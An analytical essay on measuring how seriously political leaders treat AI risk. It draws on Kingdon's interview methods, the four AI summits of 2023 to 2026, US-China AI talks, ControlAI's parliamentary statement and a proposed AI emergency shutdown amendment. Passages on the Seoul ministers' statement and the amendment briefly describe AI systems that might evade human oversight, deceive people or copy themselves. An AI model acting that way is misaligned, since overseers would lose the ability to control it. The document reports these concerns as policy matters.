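John Higley and colleagues (1991) asked holders of leading positions in the United States, Australia and West Germany to think of the national issue on which they had been most active in the past year, and to name the influential people they had regularly dealt with on that issue. Most of the people named also held leading positions, but a small number held none. This is a better question than asking who has power in general, because people can more accurately report on those they have worked with. A survey on AI risk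 could use the same method, with office-holders as a fixed core and the people they name as a separate group.

### Two uses of reputation

Researchers can choose respondents by asking people whom they consider influential. Asking respondents how seriously their colleagues take an issue is a separate step, used to measure the issue's standing, and it works however the respondents were chosen. A legislator chosen for her office can still report what her committee has been discussing, and a scientist chosen because three legislators named him may be asked only for his own opinion. Dahl's objections to Hunter apply to the choice of respondents, so they do not by themselves discredit questions about what colleagues are discussing.

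Hunter used reputation to identify both leaders and issues. He asked people in Atlanta to name the two major issues or projects before the community. Of 26 leaders who answered, 23 named a plan for growth that a downtown business association had drawn up. A plan to move traffic faster came second with nine mentions, and nothing else got more than four. Among the 14 planners and welfare workers he asked, housing and slum improvement tied with the growth plan at four votes each. The black leaders he interviewed named schools and housing as the main issues.

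All three groups lived in the same city at the same time. If Hunter had interviewed only the men at the top of his list, they would have told him almost unanimously that growth was the issue before Atlanta, and he would have had no reason to suspect that anyone disagreed. Agreement among informants shows that an issue has standing in their own circle, but it is little evidence about other circles. Interviewers studying AI risk should therefore ask respondents what has happened in their own committee, department or company over a stated period, such as the past three months. Respondents asked "Is AI risk a major issue in politics?" may guess from the news, whereas a committee member is in a position to know whether the committee has spent a meeting on it since June, and a second member can confirm the answer.

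## Kingdon's interviews with health and transport officials, 1976 to 1979

Each summer from 1976 to 1979, John Kingdon asked people in Washington what problems their field was busy with, in 247 interviews altogether. These interviews were the main evidence for his 1984 book, *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*, in which he distinguished the governmental agenda from the decision agenda. He wanted to know how subjects gain and lose officials' attention and where officials get the proposals they choose between. He did not study how Congress then voted.

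### The people and the conversations

About half a century later, the study is still a useful model for measuring an agenda by asking leaders, partly because its data are open to other researchers. *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies, 1976, 1977, 1978, 1979 [United States]* (2011), Kingdon's archive of those data, describes his interviews with people in Congress and the executive branch, along with lobbyists, journalists, academics and consultants who worked on health or transport. He chose people who were well informed and closely involved, not a random sample. If 40 per cent of them raised a subject, that figure would therefore describe only the people he interviewed, and could not be extended to everyone in the field by adding a margin of error. The 247 interviews also covered fewer than 247 people, because he interviewed many of them more than once.

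Kingdon used what Lewis Dexter had called "elite and specialized" interviewing, in which the interviewer has a two-way conversation with an expert instead of reading out a questionnaire. He treated his standard list of questions as a guide, changing the order, skipping some questions, adding others, and sometimes making a statement to see how the respondent would react. He kept the wording of the central questions roughly the same. This approach suits people who know more about the subject than the interviewer does and who would be irritated by a list of fixed answers, none of which quite fits. But two respondents may not have had the same chance to bring up a subject.

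Kingdon took notes and wrote them up immediately after each interview. He did not record the interviews because his respondents were used to reporters, and he thought a microphone would make them feel they were on the record and so less candid. He began by assuring them that "none of this is for attribution", so he could quote them but not identify them. Anonymous answers like these can count as evidence of serious discussion and breadth, but not of public positions.

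### Volunteered and prompted mentions

To turn the conversations into numbers, two coders working under Kingdon read each write-up and judged whether each subject had been very, somewhat or a little prominent in it. They also noted whether the respondent had raised the subject spontaneously or only in answer to a question. Together, these judgments gave six codes, and a seventh covered subjects that never came up. The coders used a similar scale to rate the importance of participants such as the president, interest groups, congressional staff and the mass media.

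Kingdon reduced the seven codes to two categories for almost all the analysis in the book. A subject counted only if the respondent had volunteered it and it was very or somewhat prominent in the interview. All the other codes went into the second category.

This rule can make a large difference. Suppose, with made-up figures, that a researcher conducts 60 interviews about health policy and codes two subjects.

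| Code | Hospital costs | Shortage of nurses |
|---|---|---|
| Very prominent, volunteered | 20 | 3 |
| Very prominent, prompted | 5 | 16 |
| Somewhat prominent, volunteered | 16 | 6 |
| Somewhat prominent, prompted | 4 | 20 |
| Little prominence, volunteered | 3 | 1 |
| Little prominence, prompted | 2 | 4 |
| Never mentioned | 10 | 10 |

Hospital costs and the shortage of nurses were both very or somewhat prominent in 45 of the 60 interviews, or 75 per cent. But respondents volunteered hospital costs in 36 of those interviews and the shortage of nurses in only nine, so under Kingdon's rule they score 60 per cent and 15 per cent respectively.

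The lower figure is probably the better guide to what people in the field are working on. A well-informed official can talk sensibly about almost any problem in her field when asked, and may agree that it is important just to be polite. When she chooses the subjects herself, she is more likely to name those that have been taking up her time. Volunteering a subject is still an imperfect sign of attention, since she may mention something she read in that morning's newspaper, or avoid a subject that is secret or embarrassing to her agency.

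Under this rule, if the interviewer mentions hospital costs before the respondent does, every later remark about them counts as prompted. If the interviewer opened all 60 interviews with hospital costs, the subject would score zero, however much respondents cared about it. Kingdon changed the order of his questions from one interview to another, so some subjects may have lost unprompted mentions this way. A survey on AI risk would have to ask leaders what they are busy with before mentioning AI.

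The two categories also discard useful information, because they group a subject that respondents treat as a major problem when asked with one that never came up. The first might rise quickly after an accident or a change of minister, while the second may have no one ready to take it up. A subject can also go unmentioned because the interview ran out of time. Interviewers could resolve this by asking about the subject at the end, which would not affect the count of volunteered mentions.

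On the other hand, merging "very" with "somewhat" makes the main figures more robust, because coders could disagree about which of the two applied without changing the result. Their disagreements would matter only if they were about "somewhat" versus "a little" or volunteered versus prompted.

The second boundary depends heavily on Kingdon's notes. If he forgot to write down that he had asked about a subject, the answer would look spontaneous to anyone who read the write-up. Using two coders guards against one misreading the write-up, but both worked from the same text, and there was no tape to check it against.

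### Comparing one summer with another

Kingdon coded the interviews so that he could say, for example, that an issue came up frequently in 1978 but not in 1979. He averaged about 62 interviews a summer. With an even split between health and transport, each field would have had about 31, and each respondent would have counted for more than three percentage points. Swings of 30 or 40 points between summers would therefore deserve attention, but a change of five points could come from one or two people.

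In 1976 and 1977, Kingdon interviewed everyone face to face in Washington. In 1978, he telephoned the people he already knew and travelled to Washington only to interview new ones. In 1979, he telephoned everyone and added nobody.

If the same congressional aide is interviewed in both years and volunteers a subject in 1979 that she did not mention in 1978, the change can't be due to a change of respondent. But going back to the same people excluded officials who took up their posts after the 1978 interviews, and newcomers are often the people who introduce a subject. Respondents who had been interviewed before may also have learned what interested Kingdon and prepared for it.

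Comparing everyone interviewed in 1978 with everyone interviewed in 1979 could show a change that did not happen. Suppose that in 1978 a researcher interviews 40 people from earlier rounds and 20 new people, and 12 in each group bring up a subject unprompted. That is 24 out of 60, or 40 per cent. The next year the researcher interviews only the 40 from earlier rounds, and the same 12 bring it up. The share falls to 30 per cent, although nobody has changed their answer. Comparing only the people interviewed in both years avoids this problem.

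The switch to the telephone is harder to correct for. If people say less on the phone, they will volunteer fewer subjects, and most scores will drop in 1979 for that reason alone. A rise in one subject's score while the others fell would then be fairly strong evidence of a real change, but a fall along with the rest would be weak evidence.

### What interviews add to counts of hearings, laws and news stories

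Most attempts to measure agendas over long periods use public records instead of interviews. The largest such source for Kingdon's period is the Policy Agendas Project, which sorts American records into subject categories that stay consistent over time. According to the *Summary of Policy Agendas Project Data Sets*, it covers 67,291 congressional hearings from 1946 to 1994, 16,318 public laws from 1948 to 1994, and 36,403 abstracts of *New York Times* stories from 1947 to 1994.

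Those figures come to about four hearings for every law, so a researcher who counts hearings will already pick up much attention that never leads to legislation. But a hearing takes place only after a committee has decided to hold one. Suppose that congressional staff spend the summer of 1977 comparing ways to limit hospital bills, and the first hearing on the subject takes place in 1979. A researcher counting hearings would date the start of official attention two years late. If the staff gave up in 1978 because they could find no workable plan, the researcher would miss their work entirely. An interviewer who asked the staff in 1977 what they were working on would have learned about it in either case.

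News coverage can overstate or understate how much attention officials give a subject. A plane crash may fill the papers for two weeks while transport officials keep working on railway finances, which few reporters want to cover. Kingdon's respondents could also explain why a subject had gained or lost attention, which a count of news stories cannot show.

In other respects, the counts of hearings are much better than interviews. They cover almost half a century and every field of policy, and a sceptic can reclassify the same hearings. Interviews have to take place at the time. Officials questioned in 1976 could not have reconstructed the agenda of 1956, because they would have remembered the subjects that later turned out to matter.

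Kingdon also used other evidence, including hearing records and opinion data. His team wrote 23 case studies of health and transport policy, in which two coders independently rated each possible influence as very important, somewhat important, of little importance or not important. The case studies offer some protection against respondents who exaggerate their own role, such as lobbyists who overstate the influence of lobbyists. But when the coders disagreed, they discussed the case with Kingdon until all three agreed. Since the coders worked for him and knew or could guess his theory, their agreed ratings are weaker evidence than the same ratings from an outside team would be.

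### Two fields and one interviewer

Health and transport both had established agencies, large budgets and many people who worked on them full time, so Kingdon could easily find informed respondents. A newer field may have few such people, and they may all know one another.

Kingdon's design can rank subjects within a field but not one field against another. A health lobbyist can report that hospital costs have become a bigger concern than the training of doctors, but she would not know whether the president spends more time on hospitals than on missiles. The interviews also concerned Washington, so a subject could have been prominent in state governments, which build roads and license hospitals, but rarely come up in the interviews.

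Kingdon conducted all 247 interviews himself. This kept the style of questioning fairly consistent, but any expectations he had could have affected every conversation. Arranging, holding and writing up the interviews was also a lot of work, and the coders then had to make almost 500 separate readings. A larger team could cover more fields, but its members would vary more in how they asked the questions.

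Other researchers can recalculate his percentages from the coded data, but they need special permission to read the interview write-ups and see whether they would have coded them the same way. The respondents' names are under tighter restrictions, which Kingdon's archive will relax in 2041, 30 years after the data's first release. Anyone who promises confidentiality to senior people will face the same conflict between protecting them and letting others check the results.

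Researchers have continued to interview officials using the framework Kingdon built from this study, in which problems, proposals and political conditions develop separately and policy changes when they come together. *Kenya's Health in All Policies strategy* applies it to a plan for making health a concern of the whole government. The interviewees included four officials responsible for transport, three for health, three for agriculture, and others in fields such as energy and foreign affairs. Interviewing people in many ministries about one subject can show whether it has spread beyond the specialists, which Kingdon's study of two separate fields was less suited to show. But at least eight of the Kenyan ministries were represented by only one official each, whose view had to stand for the whole ministry.

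## AI risk at meetings between governments, 2023 to 2026

Between November 2023 and February 2026, governments held four large AI summits, at Bletchley Park in England and then in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi. Each ended with a joint statement, so we can compare what governments were willing to sign at four dates. Diplomats usually negotiate such statements line by line, and the text and list of signatories are public, whereas Kingdon got officials to talk about their work by promising not to name them. AI risk had a clear place in the first two statements and almost none in the last two.

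### Bletchley Park and Seoul

Britain called its meeting on 1 and 2 November 2023 the AI Safety Summit. According to the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), the aim was to gather governments, AI companies, researchers and civil society groups to consider the risks of AI, especially from the most advanced systems, and how countries could work together to reduce them.

In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023), 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union accepted that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" through deliberate misuse or problems of control. They were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology. These concerns are close to AI risk as defined here, but the declaration also covered human rights, bias, privacy and help for developing countries.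 The signatories promised research, cooperation and another meeting, but no specific rules.

South Korea and Britain co-hosted the next meeting, the AI Seoul Summit, on 21 and 22 May 2024. Its title no longer included "safety". China Daily reported that leaders met online on the first day and ministers met in person on the second. The two groups signed different texts, both of which appear in *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (Australian Government, 2024).

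The leaders of ten countries and the EU signed a short declaration that treated safety, innovation and inclusivity as related goals. They noted AI companies' safety commitments but did not mention catastrophic or severe harm. Ministers from 27 countries and the EU went into much more detail. They wrote that a model could pose severe risks if it gave non-state actors meaningful help with chemical or biological weapons, or if it could evade human oversight, for instance by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. They planned to identify the thresholds at which such risks would become severe without safeguards, and hoped to have proposals ready before the next summit, in France.

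The ministers in Seoul used "severe" eight times and described loss of control more exactly than the Bletchley declaration had. A keyword search for "catastrophic" would wrongly suggest that attention to the risk declined between the two meetings, because the word appears once in the Bletchley text and nowhere in the Seoul texts. Someone who read only the Seoul leaders' declaration would also wrongly conclude that governments had dropped the subject within six months.

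China signed neither of the main Seoul texts. Brazil and Ireland, which had signed at Bletchley, also did not sign the ministers' statement, while Mexico and New Zealand were new signatories. The lists of signatories don't show whether an absent government objected to the wording, did not attend, or was content to let others sign.

### Paris and New Delhi

France called its summit in February 2025 the AI Action Summit. The programme had five themes: AI in the public interest, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust in AI, and global governance. About 60 countries, including China and India, signed the final text, the *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet*. The signatories praised the work on safety at the two earlier summits, but they set no thresholds and included nothing like the Seoul ministers' passages on weapons and on AI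 evading oversight.

The United States and Britain declined to sign the summit's statement. Vice President JD Vance told the summit that he had come to talk about AI's opportunities rather than its safety, and warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry. The British government said the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not adequately address national security. Britain may also have refused in order to stay aligned with the United States. But if its explanation was honest, it refused partly because the statement contained too little about danger, and counting that refusal as a loss of interest in AI risk would record the opposite of its position.

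India held the AI Impact Summit in February 2026. Safe and trusted AI was one of seven themes, with others including skills, science and economic development. More than 80 countries endorsed the declaration, this time including the United States and Britain as well as China. They called for secure and trustworthy AI but did not repeat the warning from Bletchley. The head of the American delegation said at the summit that his government totally rejected global governance of AI. It could still endorse the declaration because the text was voluntary.

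| Summit | Official title | Catastrophic risk in the final text | Signatories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | AI Safety Summit | Explicit warning about misuse and control | 28 countries and the EU |
| Seoul, May 2024 | AI Seoul Summit | Absent from the leaders' text, detailed in the ministers' | Leaders: 10 countries and the EU. Ministers: 27 countries and the EU |
| Paris, February 2025 | AI Action Summit | Praise for earlier work on safety | About 60 countries, without the United States or Britain |
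| New Delhi, February 2026 | AI Impact Summit | General call for secure and trustworthy AI | More than 80 countries, including the United States, Britain and China |

The two summits with the most signatories produced the texts that mentioned catastrophe least. Four meetings are too few to establish a rule, but the pattern is plausible because each additional government can object to the wording. A long list of signatures is therefore poor evidence of concern about AI risk unless the text is specific about that risk.

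### Why the emphasis changed

Governments continued some of the most important work that the earlier summits had started, which is evidence against one possible explanation, that they lost interest in AI risk. Britain kept the institute it had set up to test advanced models, renaming it the AI Security Institute in the same week as the Paris summit. The governments in Seoul had also backed an international scientific report on the safety of advanced AI, due in time for Paris according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. It came out in January 2025, and a second edition followed a year later. This is good evidence that officials and scientists were still working on the problem, but weaker evidence that presidents and prime ministers were still interested because, as Downs observed, new bodies often outlive the attention that created them.

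A wider agenda explains the Seoul ministers' statement fairly well. Its main part has six numbered paragraphs on safety, four on innovation and three on inclusivity. Safety got a little under half of the paragraphs even though the ministers were more specific about severe risks than the Bletchley signatories had been. Governments with few data centres or AI engineers also have good reason to put access to the technology first, and more of them joined the later summits. But governments can add new subjects without removing old ones, and the Paris signatories left out biological weapons and loss of control when their statement had room for a paragraph on either.

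Competition for investment can more easily explain that omission. President Emmanuel Macron used the Paris summit to promote 109 billion euros of planned investment in AI in France, and the European Commission announced a plan to raise 200 billion euros across the EU. A host who wants companies to build data centres is unlikely to open the meeting by discussing whether their products could cause deaths. Vance openly argued against regulation on economic grounds.

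The timing fits other explanations too. Donald Trump had returned to office three weeks before the Paris summit, with a different view of regulation from the previous government's. Each summit also had a different host, which chose the title and had the most influence over the programme. Part of the apparent decline may therefore reflect what Britain, South Korea, France and India each wanted from a summit, rather than a change of mind among the other governments. Competition for investment and the change of government in Washington probably mattered more in Paris than a general loss of interest, but four meetings with four hosts are too few to separate these causes.

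### The Security Council and the US-China dialogue

On 23 September 2026, seven months after the New Delhi meeting, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic briefed the UN Security Council on AI risk (Associated Press, *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council that it could be a risk to all...*, 2026). The Council had first met on AI in July 2023. The briefing is evidence of serious discussion, but Altman and Amodei run companies, so their warnings are not evidence that the Council's members recognized the risk.

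The United States and China held their first dialogue on AI in the same month. China's Commerce Ministry said it was part of the eighth round of the two countries' trade consultations, the state-run Global Times reported in *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng led the dialogue, according to the Taiwanese outlet UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* ("US-China AI dialogue begins").

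After Trump hosted Xi Jinping in Washington, both governments announced that they would continue the dialogue and set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two announcements, which are nearly identical, except that the White House promised another exchange on "Super Intelligence" by November and China's State Council promised one on "AI" in November. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) uses the American term. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports the White House's claim that both leaders had accepted that term.

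The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, not superintelligence as defined here. A search for the term in American documents will therefore pick up remarks about chip exports and data centres. A sudden increase in matches could be mistaken for growing concern about superintelligence when only the vocabulary has changed.

Both governments did discuss AI risk in the narrower sense. On 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), relying on the official Xinhua News Agency, reports that when Xi met Trump again in Shenzhen on 19 November, he called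 for the two countries to guard against AI's safety risks and always keep it under human control.

Trump's position was mixed. The day after the meeting he said that the two countries could work together on safeguards, but also that "Whoever wins SI wins", as quoted in Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026). He also opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, his Commerce Department issued new rules to restrict remote access to certain advanced chips. These positions may be consistent, since rivals can agree on how to report accidents while competing in other areas, but they make it hard to tell how much Trump would give up to reduce the danger.

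Bessent, who took part in the Shenzhen meeting, told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions that use AI. This was the meeting's most specific result, but his interview is the only evidence for it, and VOA noted that neither government had put it in a written statement. In its account of the meeting, China promised closer cooperation on AI. The United States had not published its own account when NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* appeared.

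UDN reported that the two sides had confirmed the follow-up exchange for 27 November, but there seems to have been no public confirmation by early December that the officials met. Three days before the planned date, Gilad Abiri's opinion article in Caixin, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) ("What should the US-China AI dialogue discuss next?"), proposed that the talks turn to what developers must do before they release a system. By early December, attention had moved to another meeting between Trump and Xi, due at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December. Sky News Arabia's *الصين ترد على تحذير واشنطن لشركاتها قبيل قمة ميامي* (2026) ("China responds to Washington's warning to its companies ahead of the Miami summit") discussed that meeting mainly in connection with trade.

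The November exchange is left blank for serious discussion because officials could have met without announcing it. The September dialogue scores at most 1 because neither government has published how much of it concerned catastrophic harm. Even a confirmed date would not have put AI risk on the decision agenda, since the two sides had planned to talk, not to choose between policies.

### What a signature can show

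Communiqués are most useful for measuring recognition. At Bletchley, governments accepted in a formal statement that AI could cause catastrophic harm and resolved to work together on it, so that group of governments scores 2. The Paris and New Delhi texts, on their own, score 0. A communiqué can also provide some evidence of breadth, because it names the governments involved, and these can include governments with plainly differing interests, such as the United States and China. Communiqués are less useful for measuring public positions. Most signatories commit themselves only in general terms, which scores 1, and the Seoul ministers' plan to identify thresholds was still an ambition rather than a specific measure.

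Serious discussion is the hardest of the four to judge from a final text. Diplomats may have negotiated a sentence about loss of control for weeks or copied it from an earlier document. The summit's programme, the staff assigned to the subject and the work that continues afterwards are better evidence.

A signature is also a poor guide to how many leaders are engaged, because a government's signature looks the same whether one minister has thought about AI risk or the whole cabinet has spent a day debating it. Suppose each of the 28 governments at Bletchley had 25 ministers, and only the technology minister in each had thought about the subject. The governments as a group would still score 2 for recognition, but the 700 ministers counted individually would score 1, because only 28 of them, or 4 per cent, would have recognised the danger.

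Governments also change, and the statements they signed or published don't show what the ministers and officials who replaced them believe. The UK government now labels its *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) as a publication of the Sunak government, which lost office in July 2024. The Biden administration signed for the United States at Bletchley and Seoul. Researchers can at least count the legislators who sign a statement as individuals, as some British parliamentarians have done on superintelligence.

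## British parliamentarians who signed a statement on superintelligence

ControlAI, a non-profit organisation that wants to prevent the development of superintelligence, began briefing British parliamentarians in the autumn of 2024. In meetings that typically lasted 45 minutes, its staff explained why they feared superintelligence and asked the politician to support a short public statement. Each signature belongs to one named person, rather than to a whole government as at the summits, so the signatures provide a fairly direct count of public positions.

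### What the signatories agreed to

ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* says that Nobel laureates, AI scientists and company heads have called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. It praises specialised AI for its benefits to science and medicine, but says superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security". It asks the UK to keep "its promise to introduce binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems".

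Extinction appears only in the statement's opening sentence, which reports what other people think, so someone who doubts that AI could cause extinction could still sign. The campaigners chose this approach because it persuades people. García Martínez (2025), who leads ControlAI's work with UK parliamentarians, explains in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* that a politician who hears the claim from a campaigner will ask for proof, but a list of famous names gives it authority.

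The rest of the statement is enough for the recognition test, because signatories accept that superintelligence is dangerous and that government should act. As a public position it scores only 1, because "binding regulation" could mean safety tests, licences or a prohibition, and two signatories might vote differently on each.

The statement doesn't mention a ban on superintelligence, though ControlAI now campaigns for one. García Martínez writes in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* that her conversations moved towards prohibition as parliamentarians came to understand the subject. Some of the statement's supporters have since called for a ban, but they shouldn't all be counted as having done so.

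### The number of signatures and the conversion rate

By mid-May 2025, García Martínez had briefed more than 70 parliamentarians, and about one in three had signed. ControlAI passed 100 supporters in December 2025. By 5 May 2026 it had 125, after more than 160 meetings, according to an evaluation on the Effective Altruism Forum by lgonza and another member of Torchbearer Community. Ninety-three of the supporters sat at Westminster and 32 in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* (Ahmed, 2026) still gave the number as "more than 125" at the end of July. Recruitment may have slowed by then, or the campaign may have stopped updating the figure.

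Some of ControlAI's staff founded Torchbearer, and the two organizations collaborate. The evaluation recommends giving ControlAI more money, and its authors disclose the conflict of interest. Anyone can check most of the total against ControlAI's published list. The list has 120 names, excluding one duplicate: 44 MPs, 44 members of the Lords and 32 members of devolved legislatures. That is five fewer than the evaluation's total, and all five missing names are from the Westminster group.

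The evaluation also reports that about 48.5 per cent of politicians signed after meeting the campaign's staff. This rate counts only politicians who had not supported the campaign before the meeting. Politicians who sign without a meeting add to the number of supporters but do not affect the rate.

The rate also excludes everyone who ignored or declined an invitation. It therefore measures how persuasive the meetings were among people willing to attend one, who are likely to be more receptive than Parliament as a whole. Dividing 125 signatures by 160 meetings gives 78 per cent, but that is an even worse measure, because some signatories never had a meeting and some meetings were follow-ups or involved only staff.

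If the campaign calculated the early and late rates the same way, the later briefings were much more successful. With 70 politicians in each half, if one in three of the first half signed, nearly two thirds of the second half must have signed to bring the overall rate to 48.5 per cent. Some people from the first half may have signed later, however. García Martínez says that recruitment became easier after 40 or 50 people had signed, because supporters introduced their colleagues and newcomers felt less exposed. But supporters probably introduced colleagues they expected to agree, so a higher rate doesn't show that Parliament as a whole was becoming more concerned.

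### Share of each House and party

According to the evaluation, the 93 Westminster signatories were split almost equally between the two Houses, so about 46 came from each. That is 7 per cent of the 650 MPs. The size of the Lords varies, but 46 peers would be 5 to 6 per cent of a House of 750 to 850 members. On this evidence, each House scores 1 for recognition, and the Commons would need 163 MPs to score 2.

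The devolved legislatures had 279 seats in total on 5 May, and their 32 signatories held 11 per cent of them. Scotland and Wales held elections two days later, so some of those signatories may have lost their seats or retired. None of the 32 could vote on Westminster legislation, so they belong in a separate count.

The evaluation puts ControlAI's support at about 8.9 per cent of all parliamentarians, which seems too high. The 125 signatories include members of the devolved legislatures, but the percentage implies a total of roughly 1,400 people, about the size of the two Houses at Westminster alone. Adding the devolved seats to the total lowers the share to about 7 per cent.

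ControlAI's list doesn't give party labels, but all 44 MPs on it won their seats at the 2024 general election, so they can be sorted by the party they stood for then.

| Party in 2024 | Seats won | MPs on ControlAI's list | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour | 411 | 25 | 6% |
| Conservative | 121 | 3 | 2% |
| Liberal Democrat | 72 | 1 | 1% |
| Scottish National Party | 9 | 5 | 56% |
| Plaid Cymru | 4 | 4 | 100% |
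| Green | 4 | 4 | 100% |
| SDLP and Alliance (Northern Ireland) | 3 | 2 | 67% |
| All others, including Reform UK | 26 | 0 | 0% |

The campaign is right to call its support cross-party, but that support is very uneven. Five small parties with 20 seats between them supplied 15 of the 44 signatories. The three largest parties won 604 seats and supplied 29, or about 5 per cent of their MPs. García Martínez found that a politician's party made little difference to how a meeting went. That may still be true, because the table doesn't show whom ControlAI approached, and one enthusiast in a party of four MPs can easily persuade the other three.

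### What a signature shows

Most MPs who have not signed have probably never had a briefing, so a missing signature doesn't necessarily mean that an MP refused. García Martínez counted 140 introductory briefings up to February 2026, and 42 per cent of the people in that sample were MPs. That is about 59 people, or fewer than one MP in ten. She first looked for parliamentarians with an interest in AI, and only later contacted people more widely.

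An MP's absence from ControlAI's list of signatories does not show a lack of interest in AI safety. Iqbal Mohamed, an independent MP, is not on the list, but he secured a debate on AI safety in December 2025, as Parallel Parliament's *AI Safety Debate* (2025) records. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science and technology committee, is not on it either. She said in that debate that her committee would hold the government to its commitment to legislate.

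ControlAI's campaign has mostly reached people who cannot write government policy themselves. Ministers can, but they also have to defend that policy in public, which makes it difficult for them to sign a statement telling the government to act. ControlAI had about one recorded meeting with a minister between late 2024 and the end of 2025. The evaluation found at least 530 ministerial meetings on AI with companies and other supporters of the industry over the same period, though many of these were probably about investment or public services rather than blocking regulation.

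Signing is a fairly small commitment for a politician. It doesn't bind anyone to a particular vote, and for a Labour MP it amounts to asking the government to keep a promise from the party's own manifesto. Many signatories had thought about the subject only briefly. García Martínez estimated that 80 to 85 per cent of the parliamentarians she met in the first months were only somewhat familiar with AI, mostly through occasional use of chatbots such as ChatGPT. Some may have gone on to study the danger, while others may have signed after a persuasive conversation and thought no more about it.

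García Martínez calls a public stance a "tangible, verifiable signal" and replies that a signature is better evidence than a campaigner's impression of a meeting. Parliamentarians are polite and will not tell a visitor that she has wasted their time. Staffers and MPs who saw a draft also warned García Martínez that nobody would sign a statement containing the word "extinction", so at least some people in Parliament expected signing to be embarrassing.

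A signature is better evidence of a politician's commitment than a polite meeting, because it is public and journalists and voters can ask the signatory to explain it. But it is still much weaker evidence than a vote, a speech or a sponsored amendment, where the politician has to defend a particular proposal or spend time on it.

The evaluation compares ControlAI with eight other British campaigns and concludes that it recruited parliamentarians unusually quickly. ControlAI recruited 125 in 16 months, or about 94 a year. Zero Hour, which campaigns for a climate and nature bill, recruited 246 in five and a half years, or 45 a year. Among MPs alone, however, both campaigns recruited about 35 a year. The People's Pledge, which campaigned for a referendum on EU membership, signed up 87 MPs in its first year, but it had a sympathetic press and a popular cause. ControlAI's pace is still impressive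 because it started with about three staff working on Parliament, no contacts there and a subject few members knew.

Signatures have preceded legislation on other issues. Friends of the Earth launched a campaign for a climate change law in 2005. During the campaign, 412 MPs signed a parliamentary motion and about 200,000 people wrote to their MPs. Parliament passed the Climate Change Act in 2008. The motion's signatories made up 64 per cent of MPs, roughly nine times the share who signed ControlAI's statement.

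### The debates of December and January

Speeches show more about what politicians think than signatures do. On 8 January 2026 the Conservative peer Lord Fairfax, one of the signatories, asked in the Lords what the government was doing to keep advanced AI controllable. His demands went well beyond the statement he had signed. According to Westminster Brief, he called on ministers to publicly recognise superintelligence as an extinction threat, prevent its development in Britain, and champion an international agreement to prohibit it.

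Peers questioned the government about superintelligence again on 26 January and held another debate three days later. In that debate, the Liberal Democrat Lord Clement-Jones, also a signatory, said that no method existed to control AI systems smarter than people, according to Parallel Parliament's *Superintelligent AI* (2026). These sessions and the December debate in Westminster Hall, where MPs can't vote, are enough for Parliament to score 2 for serious discussion. A Lords debate on 4 June is weaker evidence because Lord Holmes had asked about the case for a law covering AI across the economy (Parallel Parliament, 2026), and people want such a law for many reasons.

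The evaluation credits ControlAI with leading the effort behind two Lords debates. The debates are still evidence of concern, because peers chose to spend their time on the subject. But they are not independent of the signatures, since the same small organisation helped to produce both.

In October 2025 Ken McCallum, the head of the security service MI5, included AI systems that might evade human control among potential future threats, while stressing that he was not forecasting a Hollywood film. The House of Lords Library quotes him in its briefing for the 8 January debate. The briefing also describes teams at the AI Security Institute that work on controlling AI systems, a study of loss of control that the government commissioned from the research organisation RAND, and the Ada Lovelace Institute's proposals for compulsory testing. Breadth scores 2 because several parties, public bodies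 and outside groups are involved, although ControlAI has organised much of the activity in Parliament.

### Amendment NC12

On 18 March 2026, the Labour MP Alex Sobel and a group of colleagues tabled new clause 12 (NC12) to the government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Eleven MPs from Labour, the Conservatives and Plaid Cymru co-sponsored it. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* says the organisation worked with Sobel on the proposal.

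NC12 would have allowed regulations to let a minister shut down a data centre, or an AI system running in one, during an emergency. Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) reproduces the clause in full. The minister would first have needed reasonable grounds to believe that computer systems covered by the Bill had been compromised, that an AI system had caused or contributed to this, and that the result posed a catastrophic risk. The clause defined such a risk as a reasonable likelihood of large-scale disruption to essential services, significant damage to national security, or severe and large-scale harm to human life.

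Data centre operators would have had to install the necessary equipment, set up secure communications with the government and hold regular drills. A minister who used the power would have had to explain it to Parliament within seven days. The government would also have had to report every six months on possible causes of an AI emergency, including superintelligence.

This is a specific measure with named supporters, so it raises the score for public positions to 2. The 11 co-sponsors are better evidence for that test than the 125 signatures, because they backed something specific enough to be challenged. A critic could ask them, for example, who would decide to switch off a data centre that hospitals were using.

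MPs debated NC12 on 16 June alongside 18 other new clauses, on subjects such as food supply, election security and dependence on foreign technology. The minister, Kanishka Narayan, replied that the Bill already let the government give orders to regulated organisations when a compromised system threatened national security. According to Hansard (2026), the official record of Parliament, he said this could include ordering an organisation to stop using an AI model and isolate it. His answer is partly persuasive, since the Bill also brings data centres under regulation, but it didn't address the equipment and drills that NC12 would have required.

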